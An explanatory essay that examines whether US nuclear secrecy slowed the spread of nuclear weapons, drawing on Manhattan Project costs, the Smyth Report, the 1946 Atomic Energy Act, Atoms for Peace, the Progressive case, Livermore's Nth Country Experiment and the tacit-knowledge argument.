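# Did secrecy prevent the spread of nuclear weapons? US nuclear secrecy compared with disarmament in South Africa and Ukraine

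## What does it mean to ask whether secrecy prevented the spread of nuclear weapons?

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them. The United States built the first nuclear weapons during the Second World War, in the Manhattan Project, and has tried ever since to keep others from learning how. US law has a category called Restricted Data, under which nuclear information is secret from the moment it is created. Even so, eight other states now have nuclear weapons. South Africa also built six bombs but later dismantled them, and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

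One can read that history as eight failures of secrecy or as some 180 successes. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, points out in Asterisk that jet engines, radar and microwave ovens date from the same decade as the bomb and have spread throughout the world, while the bomb has not. He draws lessons for artificial intelligence, but any such lesson depends on what limited the bomb's spread, and secrecy is only one possible cause.

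### What a fission weapon needs

In a fission weapon, neutrons split heavy atomic nuclei, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. A state that wants such a weapon needs fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which can sustain this chain reaction), a workable design, and a means of delivery such as a bomber or a missile.

Fissile material is the costly part because it does not occur in nature in usable form, and a state needs heavy industry to produce it. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the variety that a bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate the two by a very slight difference in mass, a process called enrichment. Plutonium barely occurs in nature. Reactors make it from uranium, and a reprocessing plant then extracts it from the intensely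 radioactive used fuel.

The Manhattan Project's accounts show how the project divided its spending. The figures below come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, and the percentages come from the historian Alex Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013).

| Site or item | Main purpose | Cost to the end of 1945 ($ million) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oak Ridge | Uranium enrichment | 1,188 | 63% |
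| Hanford | Plutonium production | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | Uranium, graphite and other supplies | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | Weapon design | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | Back-up for the reactors | 27 | 1% |

Roughly 80 per cent of the money went into making fissile material, and 4 per cent into the laboratory that most people picture when they think of the project. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran that laboratory, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein explains Germany's wartime failure in the same way. German physicists were behind on several points, though not hopelessly so, but Germany never reached industrial production.

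Delivering the bomb was cheap for the United States in 1945 because it already had a suitable bomber. According to Brookings figures, adapting 46 aircraft, training the crews and supporting them in the field cost $76 million in 1996 prices, compared with more than $21 billion for the Manhattan Project itself. During the Cold War, however, delivery systems accounted for most American spending on nuclear weapons.

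Secrets could have been worth more than the 4 per cent of a bomb that the table suggests, because knowledge also affects what the factories cost. The United States built three enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, each on a different physical principle, partly because nobody could be sure beforehand which would work. A later state that knew the answer could save some of that expense. Physics was the easiest part for Washington to release, since physicists all over the world knew the basics before Hiroshima. The government held back the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering of the plants. If secrecy did slow anyone down, it probably did so by making fissile material slower and more expensive to produce.

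### The nine states, the treaty and the inspectors

In *World nuclear forces*, their annual survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) list nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Together they held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86 per cent of them American or Russian. Eight have carried out nuclear tests, the first by the United States in 1945, followed by the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960, China in 1964, India in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but Robichaud dates its first to 1967.

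The main legal barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which dates from 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a device before 1967, and obliges them not to pass weapons on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty has 191 parties, who review it every five years, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The 2026 review ended in a dispute over Iran. It was the third in a row without an agreed final document, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

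The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that states keep the promise. Under its safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors verify that none of the material is missing. An ordinary safeguards agreement covers what the state declares, so Iraq could run a covert weapons programme before 1991 while a member in good standing. The agency later drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but it binds only the states that accept it, about 140 by Robichaud's count.

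Iran shows the limits of inspection, in a dispute over where some of its uranium is rather than what its scientists know. Before Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at about 440 kilograms. A 2015 agreement had limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent. Inspectors have not been back to the bombed sites. In November 2026 the agency reported that it could no longer conclude that Iran had diverted none of its declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That is weaker than a finding that Iran has diverted some. Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, a Reuters report in Al-Monitor (2026).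 Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes how members of parliament were meanwhile debating whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Four kinds of control that go by the name of secrecy

People use the word secrecy for several quite different controls, and then credit one with the effects of another.

Secrecy in the strict sense means withholding information, as when a government classifies a report, blacks out a drawing, or prosecutes someone for passing them on. It works only on explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy. No one can make a process secret again once it is public, and scientists elsewhere may work out a secret process without any leak.

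Restricting equipment and material does not require secrecy. In 1974 a group of exporting states drew up a public "trigger list" of nuclear items that they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. A buyer can know exactly how a machine works and still be unable to get one. Buyers usually get around these restrictions by smuggling. Abdul Qadeer Khan, often described as the father of Pakistan's bomb, built an illicit supply network to do this.

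Custody concerns who guards finished weapons and who can arm and launch them. The United States keeps nuclear bombs at bases in Europe for allied aircraft to carry in a war, and Britain announced in 2025 that it would buy 12 F-35A aircraft to join this arrangement. The bombs stay under American control in peacetime, regardless of how much the host country knows about nuclear physics. Custody does involve some secrets, such as arming codes, but unlike the method for making plutonium, a code can be changed if someone else learns it.

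Another kind of secrecy hides a programme's existence, and the state that wants the bomb is usually the one keeping the secret. Israel and Iraq both hid their programmes, as the United States had done. Concealment helps a state avoid inspections, sanctions and sometimes air strikes (Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007) until the project is far along. This kind of secrecy helps proliferation, so a history that treats all secrecy as preventing it would combine measures with opposite effects.

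Strictly, the claim that secrecy prevented the spread of the bomb means that withholding information prevented it. If a government gives up because exporters refuse to sell it the equipment it needs, the cause is export controls, not secrecy.

### A test for the claim

If access to the withheld information alone determined whether a state could get the bomb, the historical record should show signs of it.

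If secrecy prevented the spread of nuclear weapons, determined states should have failed because they lacked information. An example would be a government that wanted the bomb, funded the work for years and could get material and equipment, but gave up because its scientists could not work out what to do. Wellerstein, whose book *Restricted Data* is a history of American nuclear secrecy, does not think programmes usually end this way. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he attributed failures to politics, expense, treaties, allies, enemies and saboteurs, and said that information that can be written on paper does not usually explain either success or failure. This is one historian's judgement across many cases, and it needs to be checked against individual cases.

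If secrecy prevented the spread of nuclear weapons, leaks should also have shortened projects markedly. This is hard to check because it requires an estimate of how long a project would have taken without the leak. In 1949 a US intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one within months. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project may account for all of this four-year forecast error or hardly any of it, since the error fits equally well with American analysts having underrated Soviet industry.

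Finally, if secrecy prevented the spread of weapons, more states should have started weapons programmes, and more should have finished them, after a large release of information. But states that received information usually received other help too. From the 1950s the United States shared civilian nuclear facilities with other countries under its Atoms for Peace programme, so a state that read the newly published papers might also have been receiving a reactor. A rise in programmes after disclosure would therefore be weak evidence that secrecy worked, though the absence of any rise would be somewhat stronger evidence that it did not.

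A more modest claim is that secrecy makes a capable state take longer and spend more to get the bomb, but doesn't stop it in the end. The fact that eight states have the bomb disproves the claim that secrecy is an absolute bar, but not this one. Wellerstein, a critic of the secrecy system, told D'Agostino that he did not think the argument was crazy, because if missing information adds cost or delay, diplomats have more time to work. He added that evidence for it is not easy to establish.

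The effect of a delay depends on what happens in the meantime. In 1950 there was no NPT, no IAEA and no trigger list, and Robichaud estimates that strong controls took about three decades and several shocks to build. A few years' delay in the 1950s or 1960s could have carried a hesitant government into a period when the bomb was harder to get and less attractive to have, whereas a determined government would have got it a few years later. The same secret could therefore matter much more in one country than in another.

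### What the comparison cannot show

The comparison includes South Africa and Ukraine because they gave up nuclear weapons, which limits what their cases can show about secrecy. South Africa had already built six bombs, so it did not renounce them for lack of knowledge. Ukraine had inherited finished weapons, so any obstacle to keeping them was custody. Both cases are good evidence of what else can lead a state to disarm when secrecy is no longer a barrier, such as changes in its security, outside pressure or inducements, but they do not show that secrecy was useless in keeping other states from building weapons.

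The other limit is a selection problem, and it biases the record against secrecy. Say that a government starts a weapons programme only if the bomb is worth more to it than the programme will cost. Let *V* be what the bomb is worth to that government, *C* the cost if all the information were freely available, and *S* the extra cost that secrecy adds. The government goes ahead if

*V* > *C* + *S*.

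The governments that secrecy stopped are those for which *V* lies between *C* and *C* + *S*. If a programme would cost 10 billion dollars with free information and secrecy adds one billion, secrecy stops the governments that would have paid 10 billion but not 11 billion. Those governments left no programme for historians to study. Every programme in the archives belongs to a government that was willing to pay *S*, so someone who studies only those programmes will conclude that secrecy never stopped any government, even if it stopped a dozen.

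This does little to support the case for secrecy, because a government that never wanted the bomb (*V* below *C*) looks the same from outside as one that secrecy stopped. The silence is compatible with secrecy having stopped many states or none.

The best remaining evidence is in the files of governments that considered the bomb and stopped early. Robichaud counts about a dozen states that seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons from the 1950s on, with Sweden, Canada and Australia among the first. The files would favour secrecy as the explanation if officials wrote that they did not know how to proceed, and other explanations if they wrote about money, allies and treaties. But these explanations can be hard to separate. Engineers who do not know which process works must budget for several, so their ignorance will appear in the finance ministry's papers as a programme that cost too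 much.

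## What did the United States keep secret, and what did it publish?

American nuclear secrecy began with physicists, before there was a bomb project. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled fascism, asked colleagues outside Germany to stop publishing work on nuclear chain reactions, hoping that German scientists would not think of pursuing them. Some scientists fiercely resisted the idea as an attack on scientific freedom, according to Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023) in *Roundtable Review 15-11*, a set of reviews of Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* with his reply. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. Scientists in the United States later began to censor their own work. Glenn Seaborg's group at the University of California discovered plutonium in December 1940 and sent two letters about it to the *Physical Review*, but the details did not appear until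 after the war, according to a review of Wellerstein's book in *Inference*.

The Army took charge in 1942. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had workers vetted, sites fenced off and letters censored. He also imposed compartmentalisation, the rule that people should know only what their own job required. Shapin (2021), in *Loose Talk*, reports Wellerstein's guess that about 1 per cent of the project's employees knew before Hiroshima that they were working on an atomic weapon. Oppenheimer told Groves that scientists had to be able to talk across specialities if the project was to make technical progress. Oppenheimer got his way at Los Alamos, where the heads of the research divisions met regularly to share problems and results.

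Preventing the bomb's spread was only one purpose of the secrecy. Officials also feared that Germany would build it first, and they wanted to surprise Japan. Groves wanted the United States to end the war as the only nuclear power, which meant keeping knowledge from every other country, including the Soviet Union and, in Wellerstein's reading, Britain. The project's leaders also worried that Congress would cancel something so expensive, and by Groves's count only seven members officially knew about it. Harry Truman learned of the bomb only after he became president in April 1945. When he told Stalin that July about a terrible new weapon, Stalin probably already knew from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team who was spying for Moscow. Groves later admitted to Congress that his system had been better at keeping the secret from the press, allies and legislators than at catching spies,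 as Jonathan Hunt of the US Naval War College notes in the Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues roundtable.

### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the War Department released a technical history of the Manhattan Project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, chairman of the physics department at Princeton. For security, officials had planned to add its title, *Atomic Bombs*, with a rubber stamp at the last moment, but nobody did, and it became known as the Smyth Report.

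Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, distinguishes a scientists' argument for publishing the government report from a military one. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the science administrators who proposed the report in 1944, thought the country could not make decisions about atomic energy without some basic facts. Smyth therefore addressed the report, sold as *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, to engineers and scientists who could explain the subject to their fellow citizens. For the military, Groves wanted the report to set a clear limit on what people who had worked on the project could say. There were some 500,000 of them, and many would want to talk after Hiroshima. They could discuss any of their own work that the report described, but had to treat anything it left out as secret, under threat of prosecution for espionage. Groves thought that without a clear limit, secrecy would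 break down in thousands of small leaks. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), Smyth found it curious that the people who wanted to release the most and those who wanted to release the least had both supported him.

In the spring of 1945, Groves, Smyth and the scientific adviser Richard Tolman drew up rules for what the report could include. A fact had to be already known, fairly obvious, or of no real importance for producing bombs. Tolman then checked the final draft paragraph by paragraph. The published text explained the physics of chain reactions and how the project was organised, outlined the methods of making fissile material, and gave only a minimal account of how the bomb was assembled. It covered the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering only briefly. Security was one reason, but Wellerstein thinks readers underrate another, that Smyth and most of the project's scientific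 leaders were physicists and thought of the bomb as a physics project.

Smyth later said the secrets he had left out included the barriers used in the Oak Ridge diffusion plant and an effect of xenon gas that nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from working. However, the first printing contained a sentence hinting at the reactor problem. The Princeton University Press edition omitted it, but the Russian translation, which otherwise seems to follow the Princeton text, included it word for word. Someone in Moscow had probably compared the two editions. If so, the deletion would have shown him what the Americans thought worth hiding.

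The British had been reluctant to see the report published, and some American officials argued that it would help the Soviet Union too much, but Truman approved it himself. By the end of 1946 it had sold more than 103,000 copies, according to Shapin, and Soviet scientists were reading it closely. Graham (2025), in *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, says it explained in painstaking detail how the bombs were made. Wellerstein takes nearly the opposite view, that it seems to tell readers how to make a bomb but leaves out what they would need to do it.

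Smyth defended publication by arguing that Hiroshima had already revealed the most important fact, that a bomb could be made. After that, he argued, any large industrial country with competent scientists and engineers could eventually build one. He thought it impossible to estimate how much other countries had gained from American publications or from spying, but doubted that either mattered much compared with knowing the basic principles and being certain that a bomb would work. By 1962 he did not think it very important whether continued secrecy might have delayed them by a few months, or even a year or two. He was, however, defending his own work. His claim that the report prevented further unofficial releases is also too strong, because physicists with no connection to the project were soon publishing articles with titles like "How to Make an Atom Bomb". They used open science, and Groves's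 threat applied only to people with inside knowledge.

In the roundtable by Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, the historians Sam Lebovic and Kaeten Mistry observe that the report also unintentionally encouraged the public, by focusing on physics, to believe that the bomb had a single "secret" hidden somewhere in atomic science.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Scientists and contractors pressed for further releases, and in November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to draft a declassification policy. Tolman's committee, which included Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, told Groves it was not convinced that hiding scientific information could help national security in the long term. Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who became one of the project's senior reviewers, later quoted that passage in *Physics Today*. The committee still accepted some secrecy, and it sorted the project's research into topics to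 release at once, topics whose release would serve the country's welfare and long-term security, and topics to hold back. By the end of 1946 the reviewers had declassified about 500 documents, according to the US Department of Energy's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*. Many scientists outside the project thought that was very little.

Meanwhile officials were considering a policy that would have made most secrecy unnecessary. In March 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an international authority to control uranium and the dangerous stages of production. The United States would disclose its knowledge step by step as the authority took shape. Ore and factories are much harder to hide than plans, so if the authority controlled the ore and factories, keeping the plans secret would matter less. In June Bernard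 Baruch, the American delegate, presented a revised version to the United Nations. It called for advance agreement on how to deal with violators and let the United States keep its bombs in the meantime. The Soviet Union proposed instead to ban all atomic weapons. The United States rejected this, and the talks stalled.

By then, Congress had turned towards controlling information. Early in 1946, while a congressional committee was drafting the law on atomic energy, Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Wilson (2021) suggests in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* that the category of Restricted Data might never have existed without this leak. The House of Representatives toughened the bill further by raising the maximum penalty for espionage to death or life imprisonment (*Liminal 1946*, 2013).

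The Act that Truman signed that summer defined Restricted Data as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. Earlier secrecy rules had protected particular government documents for a time, but this one covered a whole subject permanently, no matter who had produced the information. In principle, a professor with no government connection could have an idea that was a state secret. People later called such information "born secret". Wellerstein told D'Agostino that about three people probably wrote the clause.

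Many members of Congress believed that no other country could build a bomb unless American data got out. Scientists told them that much of the material was already in print and that Soviet scientists would soon work out the rest. Some leading politicians were sceptical too. Truman told his secretary of state in September 1945 that there was no "precious secret" to steal. Winston Churchill said that November that the Americans should keep secret their production methods, which nobody could hand over as a set of formulas.

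The Act also ended wartime sharing with Britain, an ally that already knew many of the secrets because it had wound down its own bomb project and sent its scientists to join the American one. Britain then built a bomb by itself.

The law was awkward to administer from the start. When an outsider wrote an article about the bomb, the new Atomic Energy Commission could censor it, which would confirm that it contained something secret, or approve it, which would seem to confirm that it was accurate. The commission usually said "no comment". One of its documents from 1947 listed "the areas in which we can make no comment".

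### Atoms for Peace

After the Soviet test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly, officials hoped secrecy would keep the United States ahead of the Soviet Union, rather than keep the bomb from everyone. David Lilienthal, the commission's first chairman, had come to office wanting more openness, but the Soviet test and then Fuchs's arrest in 1950 undid his efforts. Politicians took the Fuchs case as proof that the stolen ideas were what mattered, and tightened vetting and compartmentalisation just when the weapons laboratories needed all the scientists they could get. Secrets could also get out by accident. In November 1949 a senator calling on live television for stricter secrecy revealed that American scientists were working on a bomb a thousand times more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima.

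The case for releasing information grew at the same time. American, British and Canadian classification officials had agreed in 1948 that even perfect secrecy could not hide a scientific fact forever, and that once an enemy had discovered it, secrecy only slowed their own side. In February 1950 they decided to declassify information on small research reactors. By then, France had one and Norway was building another.

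In December 1953 President Eisenhower announced the Atoms for Peace programme at the United Nations. Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act the following year. The new law kept the Restricted Data category but opened nuclear power to private companies and made it easier to share information with other governments under certain conditions. The administration hoped for a profitable industry, firmer alliances against the Soviet Union, and a less frightening public image for the atom. Lewis Strauss, by then the commission's chairman, had to protect national security while releasing any information that would help commerce or diplomacy. The press showed little interest in the programme's ideals and asked mainly whether it might give away the secret.

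The United States published a great deal of nuclear research. For the first international conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy, in Geneva in 1955, the commission declassified research that helped fill 16 volumes of proceedings. The second conference, in 1958, produced another 33. The proceedings covered subjects from basic chemistry to uranium geology and reactor principles, and the American papers included work on reprocessing used fuel. The United States also provided exports and training. Shapin counts 17 civilian nuclear power plants in four countries in 1960 and 253 in 22 countries by 1980, although American firms did not build all of them.

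Publishing this material made some sense because officials judged danger by whether information would help the Soviet Union catch up with the United States. Soviet engineers already had better reactors than the early types, so officials could declassify those. Wellerstein points out in his book that a country without the bomb could still use such "primitive" technology to make one. For much of the 1950s, then, the United States released reactor and plutonium science while keeping weapon design secret. Because it was not trying to withhold everything a new nuclear state would need, the period is a poor test of whether secrecy could have stopped proliferation.

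Officials never found a way to clearly separate civilian from military knowledge. The gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and from 1960 the United States persuaded its allies to classify their work on it. Some supporters of nuclear weapons opposed secrecy, as did some advocates of disarmament. Edward Teller, the physicist who worked out the key idea behind the hydrogen bomb with the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, wanted much more declassified. Herbert York, who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, told Wellerstein that Teller wanted to get every applied science department in the country working on nuclear weapons.

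### The *Progressive* case and the openness of the 1990s

By the 1970s, the Vietnam War and Watergate had made many Americans suspicious of official secrecy. Howard Morland, a journalist with little training in physics and no security clearance, set out to learn how the hydrogen bomb worked by interviewing weapons scientists and reading encyclopedia articles, including one by Teller. He wanted to show that the public could understand nuclear weapons and had a right to argue about them.

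When the magazine *The Progressive* prepared to publish Morland's article in 1979, the Department of Energy offered to edit out the sensitive parts. The editors refused. According to Hunt, they wanted a fight over censorship, and the government gave them one by asking a federal court to stop publication. To make its case, the government had to argue that Morland was broadly right, which showed everyone that the article was valuable. It also had to argue that someone could create a secret by combining facts that were not secret. A judge temporarily barred the article, but similar material was already circulating, and government lawyers could not establish what was public. "Nobody really knew, and nobody could know, what was out there," one of them admitted. The government dropped the case after a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained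 much of the same information. *The Progressive* then ran the article.

The government abandoned the case, according to Wilson and to Lebovic and Mistry in the Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues roundtable. The courts have therefore never settled whether the government can forbid a private citizen to publish nuclear information he worked out for himself. Hunt writes in the same roundtable that an appeals court invalidated the concept of Restricted Data, but this seems to be a mistake, because the other accounts mention no such ruling and the category is still law.

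The largest voluntary disclosure came after the Cold War. Hazel O'Leary, energy secretary under President Clinton, renamed her department's Office of Classification the Office of Declassification. The government disclosed that it had conducted about a fifth of its nuclear tests without announcing them, and that in the 1940s doctors had carried out radiation experiments on patients without their informed consent. Classification officials met with historians who needed the records and with people who lived near weapons plants or downwind of tests. *Responsible Openness*, an advisory report to the department, praised the department's progress.

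Some supporters of openness thought it would make the remaining secrets safer. The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, concluded that the government could protect its secrets only if it kept fewer of them. Others thought openness was dangerous. A congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox investigated allegations of Chinese espionage, and officials soon tightened the rules again in the name of non-proliferation. By the end of the century, officials justified secrecy mainly as a way to stop new states from getting the bomb, after using it for many other purposes for half a century.

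### What historians make of the policy

Wellerstein doubts that written information decides who gets the bomb, partly because of how people use it. He told D'Agostino that for most technologies, putting written instructions into practice takes skill. If someone handed him plutonium and correct instructions for converting it into another form, he said, he would probably kill himself in the attempt. Soviet scientists used what Fuchs gave them to check their own results and to choose what to work on, rather than simply building from it. Wellerstein does allow for technologies where the written information is the finished product, such as the code of a computer virus.

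He has stated this conclusion with varying confidence. Shapin quotes him as saying that the United States could drop all its nuclear secrecy tomorrow without making the world measurably more dangerous. In the book, though, he writes that after very long thought he still doesn't know whether nuclear secrecy works. The second position is easier to defend, because the archives he used, which show how officials made secrets and argued over them, cannot show what a foreign government would have done with documents it never saw.

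Given this uncertainty, Wellerstein considers it reasonable to argue that secrecy gives diplomacy more time. He also explains that a sensible official would act on this argument because releasing one technical fact might help some research a little, but in the worst case it might help a hostile state, and nobody can take it back. Waiting a few years does almost no harm. An official who reasons this way about each document will hardly ever release one. Wellerstein objects to the cumulative result, an enormous collection of secrets that mostly do not matter.

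Wellerstein thinks the collection of nuclear secrets has done harm. Even scholars avoid subjects such as the president's authority to use nuclear weapons because people assume that everything important is classified, although plenty of information is public. A very small group makes decisions affecting hundreds of millions of people. He believes this helped the American stockpile grow to a size most citizens knew nothing about. Secrecy also costs money. The whole federal classification system, which covers more than nuclear secrets, cost almost $17 billion in 2016.

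The reviewers in the Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues roundtable mostly accept Wellerstein's view of proliferation, and none of them argues that secrecy kept a determined state from the bomb. They disagree with him more about what secrecy did to the United States. Falcone warns that the system's muddle does not mean it was weak, since the government executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for espionage and publicly disgraced Oppenheimer. Sudha Setty, a legal scholar, stresses the people whom secrecy hurts. She cites a 1953 case in which the Supreme Court let the government withhold the report on an air crash from the widows of three civilians. When the report came out in the 1990s, it contained evidence of negligence and none of the military secrets that the government had claimed. Wellerstein replies that he deliberately wrote more about how secrecy worked than about the harm it did, partly because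 he found its effects hard to separate from those of other events.

Lebovic and Mistry's larger objection is that trying to keep the bomb secret helped sour relations with the Soviet Union, and so helped create the hostile world that the secrecy was designed for. They ask why Wellerstein assumes that international control could not have worked in the 1940s. If it could have, then the harm done by secrecy includes a lost chance to limit the bomb by other means, which would far outweigh any benefit. Eglė Rindzevičiūtė, who introduced the roundtable, doubts that the chance existed. Stalin distrusted the West and had his own reasons for secrecy, and the designers of the Soviet bomb were loyal to him and determined not to lose the arms race. Soviet scientists did not begin to call for abolishing nuclear weapons until the 1960s.

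## How much of a nuclear weapon can be learned from documents?

Keeping a document secret achieves little if foreign scientists can work out its contents for themselves. In the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, tried to find out how much such scientists could work out. It asked young physicists with no experience of weapons to design a bomb without access to classified papers.

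### The Nth Country Experiment

Until 1960, American analysts wrote about the "4th country" problem, the question of who would get the bomb after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. After France tested one that year, they wrote about the "Nth country" instead, since any number of states might follow. Livermore's Nth Country Experiment ran from 1964 to 1967. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, has published a set of declassified but heavily censored papers on it.

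David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, started in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left for a regular job at the laboratory in 1966. They had to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" explosive force, enough that even a small number of the weapons would change a small nation's foreign relations. They could read anything in the open literature and had computer support, but had to avoid all contact with classified information. They still needed security clearances, because any weapon design they produced would be "born secret".

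They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing. The managers knew that in conversation an experienced designer might raise an eyebrow at a bad idea or look surprised at a good one, revealing something that no published source contained.

The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took about three person-years over nearly three calendar years, ending in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test". The physicists had chosen the harder of the two types of bomb the United States used in 1945, partly because they found it a more appealing problem. Two Livermore reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. Such a government could have finished sooner.

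Livermore considered the experiment a success. A State Department official wrote, when inviting colleagues to a briefing on it, that the three physicists had achieved a workable design. According to Dobson, James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

Before the 2025 release, Wellerstein (2012) argued in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that there was no evidence the design would have worked. The Livermore reviewers, using computer programs the young physicists did not have, got results that disagreed with two of the physicists' figures, and they thought the physicists' confidence in the size of the explosion was unwarranted. Wellerstein suspected that the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most (the Hiroshima bomb produced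 about 15). The new papers weaken his argument somewhat, because they include Frank's introduction to the classified briefings, in which he called the experiment a success. But the censors removed his reasons, so nobody outside the government can tell whether he meant that the bomb would have exploded as predicted or only that it would have exploded.

Even a complete success would have come from unusually able physicists at an unusually well-equipped laboratory. Asked at one briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since the laboratory hired selectively and these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. They also had Livermore's computers and library, which few small countries could have matched in 1964. Their report has an appendix on "possible security leaks" that they noticed at the laboratory and in print, so they may have picked up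 a few secrets. By one account, the design was detailed enough for a machine shop to work from, but no one had to machine a part, handle plutonium or assemble a bomb.

The physicists thought they had two advantages over the scientists at wartime Los Alamos. They knew that a bomb was possible, and they could read the large literature on nuclear physics, reactors and explosives that had appeared since 1945. The United States had published much of this literature itself. The experiment is therefore evidence about how much design secrecy was still worth in the mid-1960s. Three equally good physicists with only the literature available in 1945 might have made much less progress.

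The laboratory's report also includes an estimate of what such a country would have to spend. As in the Manhattan Project, the main expense would be fissile material. A reactor and processing plants for plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, including salaries for several hundred people. If each designer had cost $100,000 a year, a generous figure for the 1960s, the three person-years of design work would have cost $300,000, or 0.5 per cent of the cost of building the plants. Perfect secrecy about design would have protected only that small part of the work. The government still guards design information closely, and before releasing the report, its reviewers deleted even the list of published works that the physicists had read.

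### The tacit knowledge argument

In his briefings Frank also brought up a common post-war belief that the secret of the bomb could pass to another country on "a few pieces of paper". He said stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but most technical people would think understanding much harder to transfer. His own experiment doesn't contradict this, because the three physicists had no blueprints and spent three years developing an understanding themselves.

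The University of Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) later developed a similar idea much further in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argue that making nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people learn by practice and pass on by working together. They give the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do but hardly anyone can explain. Physics also requires such skills. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. But according to Dennis, in the CIA journal article *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, other laboratories could not get one working without somebody who had already built one.

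The argument is that documents carry only explicit knowledge, so if building a bomb also takes tacit knowledge, a country that obtains all the documents must still get the rest from experienced people or by trial and error. Trial and error would not necessarily be easier for the newcomer than it was for the inventors, because no instructions exist for this part of the work. Tacit knowledge can also disappear if the people who have it die without training successors, even if copies of the documents survive.

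MacKenzie and Spinardi draw some of their evidence from the Manhattan Project, whose physicists had expected the bomb to be easy to design once they had the fissile material. In their 1995 newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they write that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because its task would be too simple. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

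The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories, without asking for classified information, and MacKenzie reports the interviews in *Knowing Machines*. The designers said that their computer programs, which by then had up to a million lines of code, had not made their knowledge explicit. Even the best programs left out major pieces of physics, they said, and they were pleased if a test came within 25 per cent of the prediction. They needed judgement to know which results to trust, and a newcomer with a good physics degree took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. In the late 1980s the United States had about fifty good designers by one estimate and seventy by another. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook of weapon design and found that he couldn't.

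The factories also relied on designers' judgement. When a part had a nick or a scratch, designers had to decide whether it mattered. Designers at Livermore dealt with 150 to 200 questions like this a month for each type of weapon.

The Soviet Union had a detailed description of a proven bomb from Fuchs, but still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. It should have been much quicker if explicit knowledge were enough. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every later programme also took longer than the Manhattan Project. The programmes they could study in detail had struggled mostly with practical engineering, and few of their problems came from gaps in their nuclear physics.

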